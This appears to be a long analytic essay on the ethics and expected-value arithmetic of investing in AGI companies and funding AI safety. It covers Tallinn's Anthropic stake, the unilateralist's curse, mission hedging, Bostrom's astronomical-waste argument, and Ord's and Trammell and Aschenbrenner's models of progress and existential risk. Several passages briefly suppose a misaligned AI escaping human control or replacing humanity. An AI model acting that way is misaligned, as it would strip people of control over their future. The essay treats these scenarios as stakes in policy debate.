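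Tallinn and Wei Dai agree that well-meant investments and donations can both do harm. Grantmakers use the term "sign uncertainty" for the problem of not being able to tell whether a project's effect is positive or negative. A charity that hands out malaria nets may waste its money but is unlikely to cause more malaria. A project meant to make AI safer, however, may do harm, for instance by only making an AI product easier to sell, or by campaigning so clumsily that it discredits better campaigns that come later.

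Suppose a project has a 55% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10. If the chance of good falls to 49%, the expected value is −2. That six-point shift in opinion is too small for anyone to defend with evidence, but it determines whether the project is worth funding or worth paying to stop.

Tallinn says the problem comes up repeatedly when the Survival and Flourishing Fund debates its grants, but venture capitalists hardly ever face it. Outside AI, he cannot remember anyone worrying that a startup might do more harm than good. At one event in San Francisco, he heard leading technology executives talk of creating "lots of externalities" (effects on people outside a deal) as if these could only be good. He thinks this way of thinking is the main reason so many investors dismiss the dangers of AI.

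Wei Dai also has doubts about the donations. When someone asked whether he regretted giving up a 350-fold return that he could have spent on good causes, he said no, partly because he finds it hard to identify recipients he is confident won't make things worse. He gives the example of MIRI, which he thought should campaign for a pause back when it was trying to build a safe superintelligence itself. Now that it does campaign for one, he worries that it is too certain that AI will be misaligned, neglects other dangers, and could provoke a backlash if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. He has often regretted directing resources to others. If he is right, the second half of Tallinn's policy is as doubtful as the first, because profits from AI shares make up for harm only if the recipients do good.

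Uncertainty about whether a project is good or harmful is a bigger problem when many funders decide separately. Suppose a project is harmful, and each of twenty funders independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it good. The chance that all twenty reject it is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one funds it. This is the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic funder determines whether the project goes ahead, and if the project is harmful, that funder is also the most mistaken.

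A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy raised the curse as a concern in 2023, when another organisation set up a network through which applicants could reach more than fifty funders at once. She said that, in her experience, a substantial fraction of the rejected applications for work on the long-term future were for projects that seemed likely to do harm, not just for projects that were poor value. The network's organiser replied that its funders could share their doubts with each other, and that big funders make mistakes too. Other critics said that people had used this kind of argument to keep decisions in the hands of a small group with a poor record. One noted that Open Philanthropy had itself supported OpenAI.

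An AGI startup fits the pattern because it can approach hundreds of investors and needs only a few to agree. The natural remedy is for funders to consult each other and respect the general view. Tallinn did some of this around the time he invested in Anthropic, when he discussed the question of signalling approval with Eliezer Yudkowsky and a colleague. But consultation works only among people who share the worry. If every cautious investor defers to the others and refuses, the decision is left to investors who never ask whether the company might do harm. The curse is therefore a strong reason not to finance an AGI company that nobody else would back, but a weak one when the round will fill anyway.

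### Mission hedging

Tallinn's third reason, that his money is needed more if AI moves fast, is an example of mission hedging, which means holding assets that will gain value when one's cause needs more money. Someone who worries about AI might buy AI shares, much as a farmer insures against drought, to have money when it is most useful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a donor has $10 million to invest before giving it to AI safety. An ordinary fund would turn it into $20 million in either case. AI shares would turn it into $35 million if progress is fast and $5 million if it is slow, which also averages $20 million. Suppose, too, that a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good when progress is fast. If $1 million spent in the slow world does one unit of good, then the expected good is:

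- ordinary fund: 0.5 × 20 × 3 + 0.5 × 20 × 1 = 40 units
- AI shares: 0.5 × 35 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 55 units

The AI shares do 15 units more good, although the expected amount of money is the same. The advantage shrinks if safety organisations cannot use a sudden large increase in funding well. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told KSL after Anthropic's listing that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

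The main objection is that buying the shares may make the fast and dangerous world more likely. If that world is a million units worse than the slow one, raising its probability by 15 in a million cancels the whole gain. The effect depends on who sells the shares. A startup that issues new shares receives the money and can spend it on researchers and computers. Someone who buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, so the company gets nothing directly, though heavy buying can raise the share price and make it cheaper to raise money later. A donor who only wants the hedge can therefore buy listed shares and do much less to speed up AI than Tallinn might have done in 2021.

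Listed shares can still bias their owners, however. One participant in a discussion of such investments thought their effect on the world was marginal and worried more about this bias, since owning AI shares gives people a reason to hope for an AI boom and to play down the risk.

The hedge also fails if the donor cannot sell in time. Tallinn concedes that illiquidity is a big constraint on his giving, and that his policy does not work well if AGI arrives very soon. Current and former Anthropic employees were able to sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, before the company listed, Transformer reported. The listing has only partly solved the problem, because its rules bar holders of more than 0.5% of the company from selling for up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal. Forbes puts Tallinn's holding at about 1.15%, so he may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all of it.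 Many researchers now think that AI could change a great deal in a year, and safety organisations would also need time to hire people and finish their work. The price could also fall before he sells. If a serious accident led governments to shut AI companies down, the shares would lose most of their value at the same time as the public wanted answers about safety.

### What a $50 million investment adds

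An investor is thinking of putting $50 million into an AGI company. If she refuses, other investors will supply 90% of the money. Her counterfactual contribution to the company is therefore $50 million × (1 − 0.9) = $5 million.

These sums are tiny compared with the whole industry's spending. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion that year. The full $50 million is about 0.007% of that, and the additional $5 million is about 0.0007%. The four companies spend $5 million in less than four minutes, so if AI progress were proportional to their spending, her decision would bring AGI forward by minutes at most.

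Progress is not proportional to spending, and the timing of an investment matters a great deal. In Anthropic's first round, $50 million would have been 40% of the money raised, and the additional $5 million would have been 4%. By November 2026 money was no longer scarce. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion from its listing and accompanying share sales, at a price above its initial target range. Another $50 million would have been less than 0.05% of that, and somebody else would almost certainly have supplied it.

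Now suppose her stake grows tenfold, to $500 million, and she gives it all to AI safety. An ordinary fund would have doubled her money, and she would have given that $100 million away too. Safety therefore gets an extra $400 million, or $80 for every additional dollar the company received. The ratio is so high because her investment adds only $5 million to the company's budget, but the return on the full $50 million goes to safety instead of to the investors who would have replaced her.

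Whether $80 is enough depends on how much harm an AGI company does with an additional dollar. One measure of that harm is the amount of safety work needed to undo it. The table shows the level of harm above which she should refuse, first in the case just described and then with one assumption changed at a time. The numbers are invented.

| Case | Extra money for the company | Extra money for safety | Refuse if undoing the harm of $1 takes more than |
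|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold return, 90% replaced | $5 million | $400 million | $80 |
| Nobody would have replaced her | $50 million | $400 million | $8 |
| Her name attracts another $20 million | $25 million | $400 million | $16 |
| She gives away only 30% of the proceeds | $5 million | $50 million | $10 |
| Her shares only double | $5 million | nothing | $0 |
| AGI arrives before she can sell | $5 million | −$100 million | refuse if there is any harm at all |

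Early investors can hope for huge returns, but their money might not be replaced if they declined, and their names carry weight. Late investors do little harm but are unlikely to make an unusual profit, since a tenfold gain on Anthropic's listing price would take the company's value to about $15 trillion. Tallinn did far better than any case in the table. Even if other investors would not have replaced any of his $60 million, giving away the whole stake at the listing price would provide $260 for safety per dollar invested. But this return comes from one great success, which nobody could have counted on in 2021.

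Influence could outweigh all of this in either direction. If the investor's advice moved 1% of a $1 billion research budget from making AI more powerful to making it safer, that would be $10 million, twice what she added to the company. If she came to defend the company against regulation it needed, the harm could be much larger than her $5 million. Signalling is also hard to put into dollars. If her endorsement persuaded a few exceptional researchers to join, it might do more to hasten AGI than her money.

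In the table, each dollar also adds the same amount of harm, an assumption that critics of Anthropic's founding would reject. They think the greatest danger came from adding another competitor to the race, so the money that started the company may have done far more harm than the same amount invested later. Tallinn had the same fear when he invested. He sees no clear sign that the world would be better if he had declined, though he allows that the difference may not be visible yet.

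Most of these reasons for refusing assume that hastening AGI is bad. For someone who thinks that AGI should come sooner, the additional $5 million does good, and so do the endorsement and the researchers it attracts. Tallinn is reassured that others would probably have paid anyway, but this investor would be disappointed, and would have a reason to look for something that the industry needs more than money. Wei Dai's concern about bias still applies, because an investor with a large stake is a poor judge of the company whether or not AGI should come sooner.

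## What does a year of delay cost on a total utilitarian view, and why might safety still come first?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom gave the best-known utilitarian argument for hastening advanced technology, then explained why he thought utilitarians should still put safety first. He was writing about technology in general and about settling space. Applying his argument to AGI requires assuming that AGI is a step toward settling space, so that delaying AGI by a year would delay settlement by roughly a year. People who expect a singularity usually accept this because they expect superintelligent machines to do most of the engineering.

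### The case for speed

Stars are shining on empty planets, and usable energy is draining into black holes. An advanced civilisation could support people, or conscious digital minds, with that energy and give them lives worth living. A total utilitarian counts each year of delay as a loss, because the good lives that energy could have supported never happen.

Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars. His more cautious estimate allows only biological people:

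- An average star could support about 10^10 (ten billion) people.
- The supercluster could therefore hold 10^13 × 10^10 = 10^23 people at a time.
- If each person lives for a century, a century's delay costs 10^23 lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second of delay costs about 30 trillion lives. Bostrom gives the figure as more than 10^13.

The other estimate includes digital minds. With advanced nanotechnology, a planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second. Bostrom assumes the human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer, so one star could power 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38. Each second of delay would then lose about 10^29 potential lives.

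Bostrom mentions a third estimate, 10^46 lives per century, which another writer derived from the rate at which the supercluster's usable energy runs down. He sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could use all of that energy, and no known technology comes close to doing so.

The digital estimate is a million billion times the biological one, but Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. He also considers it a modest assumption that the lives would be good, since most people think present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide at least tolerable conditions. That is plausible for biological people, but it is harder to say whether digital minds would have good lives, or any experiences at all. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point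 out that the leading theories of mind allow for conscious machines, and conclude that it would be overconfident to rule them out.

On these figures alone, almost any acceleration looks better than almost any charity, including the malaria nets that effective altruists buy. The investor whose $50 million brings AGI forward by perhaps four minutes would make possible about 2 × 10^31 additional digital lives, or more than two quadrillion biological ones.

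### Why risk outweighs delay

The argument so far assumes that the good future will happen and considers only when it starts. But an existential catastrophe might happen first, and that would prevent all of those lives, whereas a delay prevents only a few years' worth.

Suppose a good future would be worth *V* if it started now, would last *T* years at a steady value, and has a probability *p* of happening. Waiting *d* years shortens it by a fraction *d/T*, but might reduce existential risk and so raise the probability by *r*. The expected values are:

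- start now: *p* × *V*
- wait: (*p* + *r*) × *V* × (1 − *d/T*)

For short delays, waiting is better if *r* is larger than about *p* × *d/T*. With a 90% chance of success, a billion-year future and a ten-year delay, *r* has to be more than 0.9 × 10 / 1,000,000,000, which is slightly less than a millionth of a percentage point.

The same formula shows how much delay a utilitarian should accept in return for safety. If success is otherwise almost certain, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 1% of a billion years, or ten million years. If success has only a 50% chance, the same reduction justifies nearly twenty million years, because less is lost by postponing a future that may never come. Bostrom puts the figure at more than ten million years, reasoning that galaxies last for billions of years while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. He concludes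 that utilitarians can replace "maximise expected utility" with the simpler maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

*V* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the exchange rate is the same whether a second of delay loses 10^13 lives or 10^29. A larger number makes both speed and safety look more urgent, in the same proportion.

Besides wasting starlight, a delay would put some galaxies permanently out of reach. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so nothing sent from here, even at the speed of light, can reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that this limit is now 16.5 billion light years away and that there are about 20 billion galaxies within it. About three of them pass out of reach every year. That is thousands of stars a second, but only one part in five billion of what we could still reach. The loss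 would be about 0.02% after a million years of waiting, 2% after a hundred million years, and 20% after a billion. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, which may be wrong about the accelerating expansion.

Ord (2020) says in *The precipice* that what matters is the fraction of galaxies lost to delay, even though losing whole galaxies might seem to call for "a desperate rush". The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* makes a similar estimate using a cruder method from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The universe has existed for roughly ten billion years, so we shouldn't expect it to lose much more than one part in ten billion of its potential each year.

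| What delay wastes | Share lost per year | Delay worth one percentage point of risk | Cut in risk that makes up for a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of a steady billion-year future | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years | 1 in 100 million |
| Galaxies that pass out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years | 1 in 500 million |
| Christiano's rough estimate | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million years | 1 in 1 billion |

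The first two losses add together, which lowers the delay worth accepting for a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk to about eight million years. That is still far longer than any delay to AGI that anyone has proposed.

A delay can also be worthwhile if it makes the future better. According to Ord, a year's wait would be justified if it improved what our descendants achieve in each galaxy by one part in five billion, or if it made their spacecraft faster by the same fraction. The reachable volume grows with the cube of the spacecraft's speed, so travelling at 11% of the speed of light instead of 10% could bring a third more galaxies within reach, enough to make up for a billion years of waiting.

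### What the argument assumes

The exchange rate depends heavily on *T*, the length of the good future. A billion years is reasonable if humanity stays on Earth and survives until the planet becomes uninhabitable, but low if people settle other stars, some of which will burn for trillions of years. Humanity may also die out far sooner. Greaves and MacAskill use a million years as a comparison, since mammal species tend to survive roughly that long. Reducing risk by one percentage point would then justify up to 10,000 years of delay, which is a thousandth of Bostrom's figure but still far more than enough to put safety first.

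However, a civilisation that faces constant danger has a much shorter expected future. In a later paper, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which would make 10^16 lives of a century each. He calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this works only if the reduction applies to risk over the whole billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep extinction risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, so it would have to fall about a hundred-thousandfold and stay that low. People alive today can do very little about the risk in the millionth century.

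Thorstad tests the point on a proposed $250 billion programme to protect against biological catastrophes, which would cut the risk from them by 1%. In one estimate, the programme's original analysts put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life gained. Thorstad recalculates it for a world in which total existential risk stays at 20% a century and the programme reduces the risk only in this century. The cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, because saving a civilisation from a plague is worth less if something else is likely to destroy it soon afterwards. The best global health charities can provide a year of life for about $100.

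The same reasoning weakens Bostrom's exchange rate, because a constant risk shortens the expected future and makes each year of delay a larger share of it. At 20% a century, civilisation can expect to last about another 450 years, so one percentage point of risk is worth only four and a half years of delay. Discounting has the same mathematical effect. If wellbeing counts for 1% less with each year it lies in the future, a steady, endless future is worth only 100 times its yearly value.

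| Assumption about the future | Effective length | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts until Earth is uninhabitable | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| Lasts as long as a typical mammal species | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 1% risk of extinction in every century | about 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 20% risk of extinction in every century | about 450 years | 4.5 years |
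| Later wellbeing discounted by 1% a year | 100 years | 1 year |

In the last two rows, the case for safety is no longer overwhelming. A ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point would be a mistake in both.

Few utilitarians accept the last row. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, states the usual view that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. A headache in the year 3000 hurts as much as one today. Bostrom says that his conclusion can survive some discounting, which is true if the rate is small enough. At one ten-thousandth of 1% a year, cutting risk by one percentage point is still worth 10,000 years of delay. A utilitarian should give far-future wellbeing less weight to account for the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy it, but that is a judgment about probability.

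The row with 20% risk is harder to dismiss. To avoid that result, longtermists usually rely on what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Ord argues in its favour that independent settlements across many planets and galaxies could survive disasters that would destroy any one of them, though he admits that such a civilisation might still lose its original values. Superintelligence might also protect a civilisation better than people can. Both reasons are speculative, but so is the assumption that a species able to settle the stars would face the same danger of extinction for ever. If we give the hypothesis a 10% chance, and expect humanity to last a billion years if it is true and 450 years if it is false, the expected future is about 100 million years. Bostrom's argument therefore requires only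 a modest chance that the danger will pass.

A third assumption is that the welfare of possible people counts. Bostrom says that someone who holds a person-affecting view should give much more weight to speed.

The argument also assumes that a catastrophe would destroy all the future's value. An asteroid that killed everyone and left no successors would do so. But a misaligned AI that replaced humanity might fill the galaxy with minds of its own, and utilitarians disagree about how much such a future would be worth. If it kept a fraction *w* of the value, reducing the risk by *r* would gain only *r* × (1 − *w*) of the future's full value. With *w* at 90%, a reduction of one percentage point would be worth a million years of delay instead of ten million. Even at 99.9%, it would be worth 10,000 years. The case for safety therefore holds unless the two futures are almost equally good or the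 AI's is better.

Finally, the calculation treats the end of the good future as fixed, as it would be if the stars burning out ended it. If faster progress also made the end come sooner, hurrying would gain less than Bostrom supposed. Ord has modelled this possibility separately.

### Does putting safety first mean waiting?

Bostrom's argument shows how long a delay a utilitarian should accept for a given gain in safety, but not whether delay would make AGI safer. A ten-year delay might give researchers time to solve hard problems, or it might give a reckless developer time to catch up with a careful one. Even a two-percentage-point change in the risk would matter far more than ten years of unused starlight, so the delay would be well worth it if it lowered the risk by that much and a terrible mistake if it raised it by that much.

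Delay also exposes humanity to other dangers for longer. The *Astronomical waste* entry uses an illustrative risk of 0.1% per decade. At that rate, a decade of delay loses a thousandth of the future's expected value to possible catastrophe, which is a million times the roughly one billionth lost to unused resources. If AGI would end dangers such as engineered plagues and nuclear war, then on a total utilitarian view postponing it does harm mainly by prolonging those dangers.

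In practice, this means a delay has to reduce the risk from AI by much more than a millionth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. If other risks total 0.1% a decade and AGI would remove them, a ten-year delay has to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. If they total 10% a century, it has to cut that risk by about one point. At that higher rate, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity may find it easy to believe that ten years of work would bring the chance below 9%. But someone who puts the chance at 0.5% would have to reject the delay, because even making AI perfectly safe would gain only half a point.

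Two people can accept Bostrom's maxim and still disagree about timing. One wants to slow AI down because she thinks it is the greatest danger, while the other wants to speed it up because he thinks it is the best protection against other dangers. The EA Forum entry leans towards caution because it attributes most existential risk to new technology, which progress would bring sooner. But it agrees that the decision should depend on how speed affects risk.

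The maxim explains much of how effective altruists have spent their money. A longtermist who accepts it has no reason to pay an AGI company just to finish sooner. The investment has to make a good outcome more likely, which is how Open Philanthropy justified its grant to OpenAI and how Moskovitz explains his stake in Anthropic. For the investor who gains four minutes, an increase in existential risk of about one in 130 trillion would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody can measure an effect that small, but it is hard to believe that her choice of company and what she says to its founders would change the risk by less than that.

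### Tiny probabilities and enormous numbers

Anyone who maximises expected value must give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Suppose a donor can either save a million people for sure or take a one-in-10^20 chance of creating 10^30 happy lives. The gamble has an expected value of ten billion lives, 10,000 times that of the sure option, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

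Greaves and MacAskill estimate the expected value of donating to AI safety. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century, which they consider very cautious because expert estimates tend to range from 1% to 10%. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. That spending would reduce existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, so a $100 donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe. With their main estimate of 10^24 future lives, the donation saves a trillion lives in expectation. The same $100 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives.

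The figure of 10^24 depends on possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill worry that their case would then depend on tiny chances of very speculative futures, so they repeat the calculation for a million years of life on Earth with ten billion people per century. That gives 10^14 future lives and makes the $100 donation worth 100 lives, still 4,000 times as good as the nets. But they acknowledge that their case may require a controversial assumption about very small probabilities.

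One way out is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion. A donor who did so would refuse to give $100 to AI safety. But if a million people each gave $100, their $100 million would have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, on the same assumptions. Under this rule, each of them would ignore a chance that they ought to take as a group. This resembles the problem of the ten investors who each thought their own money made no difference.

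Fanaticism is a much smaller problem for the choice between speed and safety than for the choice between safety and malaria nets. Whether society should build AGI this decade or next depends on probabilities of a few percent, which are large enough for governments and insurers to act on. The trade-off between risk and delay doesn't depend on an enormous population either. If humanity lasts only 10,000 years and never leaves Earth, reducing the risk by one percentage point is still worth a century of delay. Bostrom's initial case for speed is more fanatical than the case for safety, since it treats single seconds as important only because each one might contain 10^29 lives.

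One defender of acceleration objected on moral grounds in 2026 that once more than 10^23 possible people count, the billions now alive become a rounding error, and that no theory with this consequence deserves to be taken seriously. Total utilitarians do give each living person the same weight as anyone else, but the living are so outnumbered that their needs, such as a cure for cancer, hardly affect the total. This is a good reason to doubt total utilitarianism, or to combine it with special duties to people who already exist. But anyone who rejects total utilitarianism for this reason can no longer cite the potential lives lost to delay in the Virgo Supercluster as an argument for speed.

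### Can anyone predict effects so remote?

The calculations also need probabilities for events that nobody has observed, and they assume that we can foresee at least roughly how our actions will affect them. Philosophers use the word cluelessness for the worry that we can't. Almost any act has effects that spread through the rest of history. A driver who stops to let someone cross the road may change when two people meet and which children they have, and one of those children's descendants could be a tyrant. In such cases we have no more reason to expect a tyrant than a great doctor, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation and the driver can ignore them.

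AI policy is a harder case because of the sign uncertainty that already troubles grantmakers. They have specific reasons to think a grant could help and specific reasons to think it could do harm, with no obvious way to weigh them. Suppose a donor can tell only that a grant would do something between reducing existential risk by 0.02 percentage points and increasing it by 0.01. With 10^24 future lives at stake, the result is between a gain of 2 × 10^20 lives and a loss of 10^20, so the size of the future makes the decision seem more important but no clearer.

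Matthew Barnett of Mechanize argued in 2026 that only near-term effects are predictable enough to guide policy. On this view, we can roughly predict how faster medical research would help people over the next few decades, but not how a pause in AI would affect the world in a million years. Policy should then be based on the foreseeable benefits, which favour acceleration as long as the immediate risk is low.

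Barnett has also argued that longtermists apply a double standard. A critic told him that a year's acceleration would gain only about one part in ten billion of the resources in space. Barnett asked what the critic was comparing this with, since calling the gain tiny implies that some other action would have much larger lasting effects. If the effects of acceleration fade over time, he asked, why wouldn't the effects of that other action fade too?

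Greaves and MacAskill would answer that some effects last because the world enters what they call a persistent state, a condition it can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, as the chance that humans would evolve again is minuscule. We can see that preventing it matters if we expect that humanity, having survived the present danger, will probably still be around in the distant future and that people's lives will be good on the whole, even if we can't forecast their politics or technology.

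Asteroid tracking shows how well this can work. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and found over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that every $100 spent reduced the risk of extinction by at least five parts in 10^16. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but there is little doubt that tracking lowers the risk. Astronomers can predict orbits, and early warning gives people a better chance to deflect a large asteroid or store food.

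Acceleration also has a lasting effect, which is very predictable in one respect: a civilisation that sets out a year earlier can reach about three more galaxies. This answers Barnett's charge of a double standard. Longtermists can set this gain aside even if it never fades, because physicists can calculate it and it is small compared with extinction, which would lose everything within reach.

Barnett's argument is stronger against claims that a particular policy makes extinction less likely. Greaves and MacAskill's reply shows that extinction would be permanent, but not that anyone can predict how a pause, a safety grant or an investment in Anthropic would change the chance of it. The risk from AI can't be calculated from an orbit, as the risk from an asteroid can. Their estimate that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes is a judgment, and they say there is no hard quantitative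 evidence on the question. They suggest funding research into which interventions work, or saving money until someone finds a good one. Either is sensible if the uncertainty is likely to shrink before AGI arrives, but saving is a poor plan for someone who expects AGI within a few years.

The most important prediction is also less remote than Barnett's argument implies. Whether an AI system will escape human control in the 2030s is a question about the near future, like whether AI will cure cancer in that decade. Both forecasts are uncertain, but someone confident enough to count on the cures can't easily dismiss every forecast of catastrophe as guesswork. If nobody can tell whether a delay would raise or lower the risk, near-term benefits should decide the matter, as Barnett says. But if there were good evidence that a delay would lower the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage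 point, then with 10^14 future lives at stake, the delay would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

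## Does faster progress make the long-run future better or only bring its end closer?

Bostrom's argument for speed assumes the good future ends at a fixed time. Ord's model in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* also covers the case where faster progress brings the end sooner. He plots the value humanity produces at each moment as a curve. For a utilitarian, the height of the curve is total happiness minus total suffering at that moment, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. Advancing progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left, so people reach every later level of knowledge, wealth and wisdom a year sooner.

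### A year gained or a year lost

Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value this year and will produce 10 units in its last year. The value of a one-year advance depends on what happens to the end date:

- If the end date stays fixed, perhaps because a dying sun sets it, humanity skips a year at today's level and gets an extra year at the final level. The future gains 10 − 1 = 9 units.
- If the end also comes a year sooner, perhaps because humanity will eventually invent something that destroys it, humanity skips a year at today's level and gets nothing in return. The future loses 1 unit.

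More generally, let *a* be the value produced this year, *z* the value produced in the final year, and *d* the length of the advance in years. The advance adds about (*z* − *a*) × *d* to the value of the future if the end date is fixed, and subtracts about *a* × *d* if the end also comes *d* years sooner. Value is lost in the second case even though most years are better than they would have been, because the good years only arrive sooner and people live through the same history with *d* years missing.

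Neither result depends on how long humanity lasts. The year is worth nine units whether the future is a million years long or a billion, while reducing existential risk is worth more the longer the future is. Ord therefore ranks safety above speed, as Bostrom did. He adds that advancing progress by a full year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year, so it should be much easier to improve the chance of survival by an equally valuable amount.

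In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord lists some endings whose timing doesn't depend on progress, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and the death of the sun, and others that faster progress could bring forward, such as nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow decline into bureaucracy. He doesn't say which kind is more likely, but he complains that people who praise progress hardly ever ask, even though whether advancing it is good or bad depends on the answer.

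A one-year advance in progress might also bring the end forward by only a fraction *m* of a year. The gain in the example is then 10 × (1 − *m*) − 1, which is positive as long as *m* is below 0.9. So haste is still worthwhile unless each year gained brings the end forward by almost eleven months or more.

Someone who expects a singularity might object that AGI would make all later progress faster, which is much more than a year's advance. Ord calls such a permanent change a speed-up, and its value grows with the length of the future. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, a speed-up is good when the final year is better than the average year, but if faster progress brings the end closer, a speed-up is bad because humanity runs through the same history in less time. Ord doubts that altruists can often cause a speed-up. Farming made history move faster, but people invented it independently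 in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers only brought forward something that was coming anyway. AGI looks similar, since several rich companies are trying to build it. An investor who hastens it is responsible only for the time gained, which might be minutes.

### What supporters of progress reply

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that, because we don't know whether faster progress would bring humanity's end closer, we should act as if the date of that end is fixed. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably fragile, badly governed and confined to one planet, so it had less to lose than one that lasts until the stars burn out, which has probably spread widely and become wiser. If most of the possible value lies in worlds where the end date is fixed, people should do what is best in those worlds, which is to speed up progress.

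Ord's formulas partly support this. If *q* is the chance that the end is fixed, a one-year advance in the example has an expected value of *q* × 9 − (1 − *q*) × 1, which is positive whenever *q* is above 10%. If humanity settles the galaxy and its final year is worth a million times as much as this one, the expected value is positive whenever *q* is above one in a million.

However, the final year could be worth less than this year if civilisation dwindles as the stars die, and then an advance would do harm even with a fixed end. The best advance would last until civilisation reached its peak and then stop. The bet also assumes that haste leaves the chance of survival unchanged, but the essay itself admits that people who hurry tend to be careless. Suppose the two kinds of ending are equally likely, so that a year's advance is worth 4 units. A million-year future at 10 units a year is worth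 10 million, so lowering the chance of reaching it by one in 2.5 million would cancel the gain.

A more familiar reply is that Ord ignores discounting. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a year lost a thousand years from now counts for less than one twenty-thousandth of a year lost today. If value soon rises to 10 units and humanity lasts a thousand years, an advance is then worth almost 9 units even if it also makes humanity end sooner, because the distant loss is discounted to almost nothing.

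Ord accepts that people should discount money, because they can invest it and it does less for them as they get richer, but he rejects discounting wellbeing itself. He cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when someone else received a benefit, even if they were impatient for their own. If progress is good only because society cares little about the last generations, he says, the case for it is "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". A total utilitarian can't accept that case, though a government might.

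Progress might also lengthen the future by protecting people from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord would be glad if this worked, but natural dangers pose little risk of extinction, and progress seems to be adding larger risks. He is also open to advancing only the helpful kinds of progress. But if advancing everything does harm and advancing some parts does good, then advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything, which is a problem for anyone who wants to hasten technology in general. Moral and institutional progress would be likely candidates for advancement, and some technologies for delay.

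### Can speed lower the total risk?

Ord allows that an advance might skip some of the danger along with a year of value. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, develops this possibility into a full argument for faster progress. Open Philanthropy helped pay for their research, so the movement's main grantmaker has supported an argument for faster technology as well as work on AI safety.

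In the simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the technology people have. Nuclear weapons raise it, for example, and vaccines lower it. The chance of survival is *e* to the power of minus the sum of the yearly risks over all future years. Suppose the risk is 0.2% a year for the next century, after which new technology makes humanity safe. The risks add up to 0.2, so the chance of survival is about 82%. If people pass through the same technological stages in fifty years, the risks add up to 0.1 and the chance of survival rises to about 90%.

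In this model, speed doesn't make the world more dangerous overall, because the dangerous stages end sooner as well as start sooner. People living through this faster period might conclude otherwise, because they would see the yearly risk rise sooner. If no safe stage lies ahead, catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed. An advance then can't lower the chance of survival, but it can shorten the time humanity has left, which is the loss Ord describes.

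Permanent stagnation is eventually fatal in this model, because even a small yearly risk accumulates without limit. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years. Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The online essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* accepts that stagnation is dangerous but points out that progress may be more dangerous. A temporary delay, unlike permanent stagnation, adds only a few years of risk.

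The simple model gives no reason to expect a safe stage, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Poor people need the consumption and take the risk. As they get richer, an extra dollar adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows it as countries get richer. Faster growth makes people rich enough to be careful sooner, and the prospect of a better future also makes them more careful now.

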